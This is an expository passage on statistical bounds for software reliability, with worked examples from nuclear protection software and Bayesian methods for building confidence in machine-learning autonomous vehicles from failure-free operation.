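The new bound depends on the width of that bell curve, σ, measured in natural logarithms. The height of the curve is never more than 1/(σ√(2π)), which limits how many faults can have rates close to the worst one. Adding up the contributions r · exp(−rT) under that limit gives

N / (σ√(2π) · T)

The number that replaces e is 5.0 for σ = 2 and 7.5 for σ = 3, so the bound is about two to three times tighter. With ten faults, 1,000 hours of use and σ = 3, the minimum mean time between failures rises from 272 hours to 752. The original bound is better when σ is below 1.08.

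Bishop and Bloomfield tested the reasoning on PREPRO, a program of more than 10,000 lines. The frequencies with which its blocks ran were close to log-normal, with σ around 2.4, but differed noticeably from it at the peak and in the tails. The 28 known faults were in blocks that ran about as often as the rest, as far as so small a sample can show. The chance that running a faulty block would cause a failure varied a hundredfold between faults, although the model assumed it was constant. This variation was small compared with the variation in how often the blocks ran, and the failure rates were still close to the prediction.

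Bishop and Bloomfield then applied the bound to failure data from the Stratus operating system, for which R. E. Mullen had estimated σ at 2.68. With that value, the bound is about 2.5 times tighter than N/(eT) and stays close to Mullen's fitted curve over long periods. But Mullen had estimated both σ and N from the failure record, which an assessor doesn't have before release. For use at that stage, Bishop and Bloomfield offer a rough formula that predicts σ from the number of branches in the program. It gives 2.05 to 2.57 for PREPRO. The predicted σ changes slowly with program size, which is consistent with the values between 2.5 and 3.5 that Mullen found for seven operating system products.

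### If the estimate of N is wrong

All these refinements still multiply by the number of faults, N, which nobody can verify. If testers find more faults than predicted, the bound is invalid, and an assessor who then raises N is fitting the prediction to the results. Bishop's 2002 comparison with field data from a commercial teleswitch has this weakness, because he set N at 50% more than the number of faults already detected.

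Bishop and Bloomfield reply that their method at least needs no prior belief about failure rates, and that the average of N is enough. But that average has to be right. If a company expects ten faults per program and the true average is thirty, the error could eliminate the whole margin seen in the 200,000-line system. Counting only dangerous faults makes N smaller but no easier to check. Testing as though there were one fault helps only when the estimate is below one.

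Bloomfield and Guerra consider whether the known faults are only a small part of the total, as the old IBM data on very rare faults might suggest. They answer that their company's products were small and had run for many years in the field, so a large class of hidden faults would have had to go unnoticed all that time. Even a thousand faults that each appear once in 5,000 years would together cause only about one failure every 44,000 hours. Missing them hardly matters for a system that may fail every few hundred hours, but it would be disastrous for a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

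Unfamiliar problems and tight deadlines may lead people to make more mistakes and catch fewer of them. A model that treats making mistakes and catching them as independent would then underestimate the chance of a very high N.

For further work, Bishop and Bloomfield propose starting from a probability distribution for N and updating it by Bayes' rule as testers find faults. An assessor would then have to specify how likely the tests are to reveal different kinds of faults, which probably means assuming a distribution of failure rates after all.

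## Using failure-free operation to support claims about machine learning systems

An engineer assessing a reactor shutdown program can compare the code with a specification, but nobody can write an equally detailed specification for recognising a pedestrian. Developers instead train a machine learning system on examples, which produces a large set of numerical weights that people cannot check line by line. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini therefore argue in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022) that the safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to depend on evidence from driving, first in simulation and then on real roads.

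The worst-case bound N/(eT) is hard to apply to machine learning systems. It requires a number of faults, and a trained model has no countable list of them. It also assumes that each repair removes a fault and does no other harm, whereas retraining changes many weights at once and can make the model worse at something else. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to repair a machine learning system may make its pfd rise and fall with no clear downward trend. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few prior beliefs and a record of operation, so researchers have used it instead of the bound for vehicles.

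### How many miles are enough

American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A vehicle exactly that safe would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a fatal accident. By the standard calculation, an autonomous vehicle therefore has to drive that far without a fatal accident before anyone can be 95% confident it is at least as safe as the average driver.

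A strong prior belief reduces the distance required. Bishop and colleagues cite a conservative Bayesian analysis in which it falls to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than the target. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. In the worst case, the assessor's other 10% of belief is that the vehicle is only just worse than the target. Such a vehicle has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a fatality, while the much safer one has a 99% chance, so covering that distance without a fatality multiplies the odds by 99/47, or about 2.1.

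Most of the reduction in required miles comes from the prior. If the assessor began with only 50% confidence, the same calculation would require about 273 million miles.

A good vehicle can also fail a test of this length. One twice as safe as the average driver would have a 78% chance of a fatal accident within 275 million miles.

Many manufacturers add a safety monitor, a separate and simpler system that can brake or take other emergency action. This may make the vehicle safer, but it does not shorten the test, because nobody can tell how well a monitor protects a particular vehicle without testing the two together.

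### Growing a fleet in steps

Bishop and colleagues propose confidence bootstrapping, which starts with a more modest claim, such as a 90% chance that a fleet will have no accident caused by its self-driving function over the next year. If no such accident occurs that year, the longer record can justify a claim about a longer period or a larger fleet.

The assessor starts with a probability that the vehicle has no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case survival formula then gives the chance of a further accident-free period, which depends only on how long that period is compared with the past one. If the starting probability is 0.92, a million kilometres without an accident supports 95% confidence that the fleet will drive another five million without one.

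A growing fleet uses up that allowance faster than a fleet of constant size. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet's total operation increases with the square of time. Suppose the record after time t supports k times as much future operation. Past and future operation together are then k + 1 times the past alone, which takes √(k + 1) times as long to accumulate. The future period is therefore

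(√(k + 1) − 1) · t

With k = 5, one year of safe operation supports a claim of about another year and a half of safe operation. The production rate cancels out as long as it stays constant. The table gives the starting probabilities needed for 95% confidence.

| Starting probability of no dangerous faults | Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Future time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of past time |
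|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 1.45 |
| 0.93 | 10 | 2.32 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 9.05 |

Failure-free driving adds the most support when the claim covers a short period of future operation. To support a claim covering a hundred times the past operation, the assessor has to be about 95% sure from the start.

In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles on a controlled site for two years without an accident. Those 120 vehicle-months are enough to support another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach that total, but if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will reach it in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the supported period above 15 months. A manager can therefore slow production to keep the risk within the limit.

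The method cannot justify the pilot itself. Before any driving, a starting probability of 0.92 guarantees only a 92% chance of avoiding an accident, which is less than the required 95%. Somebody has to accept that initial risk on the basis of the development and testing evidence.

### Mine trucks and mass-market cars

A substantial chance of having no dangerous faults is most plausible for vehicles in controlled surroundings, such as a crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open-pit mine. Their tasks are limited and there is less pressure to move quickly. A monitor that brakes when an obstacle approaches too fast might be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Bishop and colleagues think the method could probably support safety claims covering these vehicles' whole working lives.

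They do not expect such a belief to be justified for cars sold to millions of people for use on public roads. Dangerous situations in traffic can be too complex for a simple monitor, and passengers will not accept a car that stops whenever safety is in doubt. The method can still help at the beginning, if the assessor has some confidence that the accident rate is low enough to treat as zero for a short time.

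Suppose a company is 80% confident that its car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of avoiding an accident at each new stage. A safe record then supports three times as much future operation. After one safe month with one car, the company can run three cars for a month, and then nine for another month. These 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars.

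At 10,000 kilometres per car each month, the approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres. A car that met the assumed limit would have a 1% chance of an accident over that distance. But that is only about 0.2% of the 275 million miles in the standard calculation, so this method can help manage early trials but cannot establish that a car is as safe as a human driver.

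### Where the prior belief comes from

Adelard has tried to set out what evidence could justify such beliefs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for autonomous systems' safety cases, with funding from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

One template covers a machine learning sensor, such as a camera system that recognises objects. Evidence about the training data, the algorithm, the tools and the developers' competence provides a prior belief about how well the sensor works. Simulated and real trials then update that belief. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest conservative Bayesian inference as one way to combine the prior belief with the trial results, a step they call "extremely important and technically challenging".

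For each claim, Bloomfield and colleagues also list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. For example, the trials may have missed critical situations, or the conditions of use may have changed since the developers collected their data. Developers also tend to measure accuracy on a set of images, while the safety case needs a failure rate in use. Bloomfield and colleagues find the available measures hard to compare and combine, and say that inferring a sensor's reliability from them needs further research. An assessor who follows the template will know where a figure such as 80% belongs in the argument, but will still have to find a way to justify it.

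### After an accident

As in Strigini and Povyakalo's original method, a single failure destroys confidence that rests on the absence of faults. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it meets its target. A car that averages one accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident in the first 10 million and a 50% chance in the first 70 million. After an early accident, the assessor has to decide whether the car is safe enough but was unlucky, or had only been lucky until then. Bishop and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their method could not distinguish these cases.

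*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, by Salako and Muhammad (2025) of the Centre for Software Reliability, gives a formula for the worst-case chance that a system will get through a future series of demands. The formula applies after any number of successes and failures. The assessor divides the possible values of the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) into ranges and states a probability for each. For the worst-case chance to recover after a failure, the assessor needs good grounds for believing that the pfd is very small but not zero. With too few ranges, the worst-case chance stays at zero however many successes follow.

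They also show how much a familiar result depends on the exact shape of the prior. If the prior treats every pfd as equally likely, 4,602 successful demands justify a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges and assumes the worst within each, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end. With one failure, the same change raises the total from 9,229 to between 52,000 and 63,000.

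These are not realistic targets for a carefully developed system, because a prior under which all pfds are equally likely puts 99.9% of the probability on values worse than 1 in 1,000. But the tenfold difference shows that much of the apparent strength of 4,602 successes came from an assumption about how probability was spread within the ranges. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the worst case depends on the statistical model, so the result may be too optimistic if the model is wrong.

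### When real use differs from the tests

Safe driving in summer is poor evidence of safety in winter, and one test car cannot sample every region where a future fleet will operate. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much such differences between testing and real use matter for a nuclear protection system that faces several types of demand. For each type, they divide its share of real use by the number of failure-free tests it received. A conservative upper limit on the probability of failure per demand is the largest of these ratios multiplied by ln(1/α), where α is the permitted doubt (0.05 for 95% confidence).

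Their example has 3,000 tests divided among five types of demand, with only six tests of the rarest type. If real use matches the tests, the limit is about 0.001. If the rarest type makes up 10.2% of real use rather than 0.2%, the exact limit rises fortyfold, to 0.04. Six tests are very weak evidence, since a system that failed on 39% of those demands would still have a 5% chance of passing all six.

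Running extra tests is a fairly easy remedy. After 300 more tests of the rarest type, a shift of the same size towards any one type can raise the limit by a factor of only about 2.3, and after 300 more of every type, the original limit still holds.

This works if engineers can list the types of demand and test each one properly. They have such a list for a nuclear plant but not a complete one for public roads, and extra tests cannot cover a situation that nobody thought of. Bishop's earlier correction, based on how often each part of a program runs, also helps little, because a typical neural network performs much the same calculations on every input.

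### When failures come in clusters

The calculations also assume that the result of one demand does not affect the chance of failure on the next. Driving may not meet this assumption, because a sudden change in conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and a long easy stretch can hide its weaknesses.

Salako and Xingyu Zhao examined what happens if an assessor has some doubt that tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd and the chance that one failure will follow another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies the method to a nuclear protection system, and a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extends it to vehicles.

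In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim 1 in 10,000. If the assessor also assigns a 5% probability to failures being clustered, their worst-case formula gives the following results.

| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
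| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 100,000 | above 99.99% | 85% |
| 500,000 | almost 100% | 9% |

More successes eventually reduce confidence because they never count against one bad explanation, which is that failures are clustered. In the most extreme form of clustering, a system either passes every test or fails every test. If its pfd is slightly worse than 1 in 10,000, it still has about a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are. A system whose failures are independent, with a pfd of 1 in 100,000, has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests and less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000. A very long clean record therefore starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the testers were missing failures.

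Confidence does not collapse if the system may have no faults, because a fault-free system would also pass any number of tests. With a 70% chance of no faults and a 5% chance of clustering, confidence levels off at about 93%. But Salako and Zhao think vehicle software based on machine learning cannot be expected to be fault-free.

Bishop and colleagues regard independence as a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare, and the two columns in the table stay close at first. But even a small doubt about independence can matter later. In another of Salako and Zhao's calculations, which excludes the possibility that the system is fault-free, 100,000 successes support a pfd limit of about 1 in 21,000 with 99% confidence. A 0.35% doubt about independence weakens that limit to 1 in 10.

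The best response is to look for separate evidence that the tests were representative and that the testers would have noticed a failure. A few failures can also help, since they show that the system does not simply pass everything. Confidence can then grow towards certainty if the prior evidence is strong enough, but each failure greatly increases the amount of operation needed. In the vehicle example, the failures are fatal accidents, so no one would choose to gain confidence this way.

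### Retraining

If a company retrains a model, the new version may have a different pfd from the version that built up the safe record. Bishop and colleagues expect this to be a much greater problem for mass-market cars, which companies update frequently, than for vehicles in factories or mines, where engineers traditionally avoid changing safety-critical functions.

At 10,000 kilometres per car each month, a thousand cars would need about 11 months to drive 69 million miles and nearly four years to drive 275 million. The company would have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

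One could reply that an update should make the car safer. If the company can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it can count the old version's record, and any resulting error will be on the pessimistic side. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to several cases like this, including some where the assessor is unsure whether the change was an improvement. Bishop and colleagues had not yet combined those results with confidence bootstrapping when they wrote their 2022 paper.

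It is hard to show that the update has done no harm. A retrained model can do better on a large test set and still become worse in a rare situation that the test set barely covers. If fatal accidents are already too rare to measure directly, a small increase in their rate will be just as hard to detect.

The environment can also change. Roads may become easier for autonomous cars as more such cars are in use, which would make the earlier record pessimistic, but an assessor needs evidence before relying on that.

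### Incomplete records

Even an accurate count of failures may omit important information. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but some records show only that it failed, not in which way.

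The missing detail makes no difference while there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after one. Suppose a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, and nearly all its errors would be unnecessary interventions. One missed danger would then be very strong evidence that the monitor was not good, but an assessor who knew only that one failure had occurred would not realise this.

In their example, the assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in 9 billion. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account may need another 10 trillion correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. At ten decisions a second, that would take nearly 32,000 years of driving in total across the fleet. If the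 assessor thinks a good monitor might never make one of the two types of error, no number of further correct decisions is enough.

These results come from theorems and illustrative numbers rather than records from real vehicles. But they suggest that an assessor with incomplete records should calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest.

Better records can be hard to obtain. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad assume that those judgements are correct and leave the effect of mistakes for others to work out.
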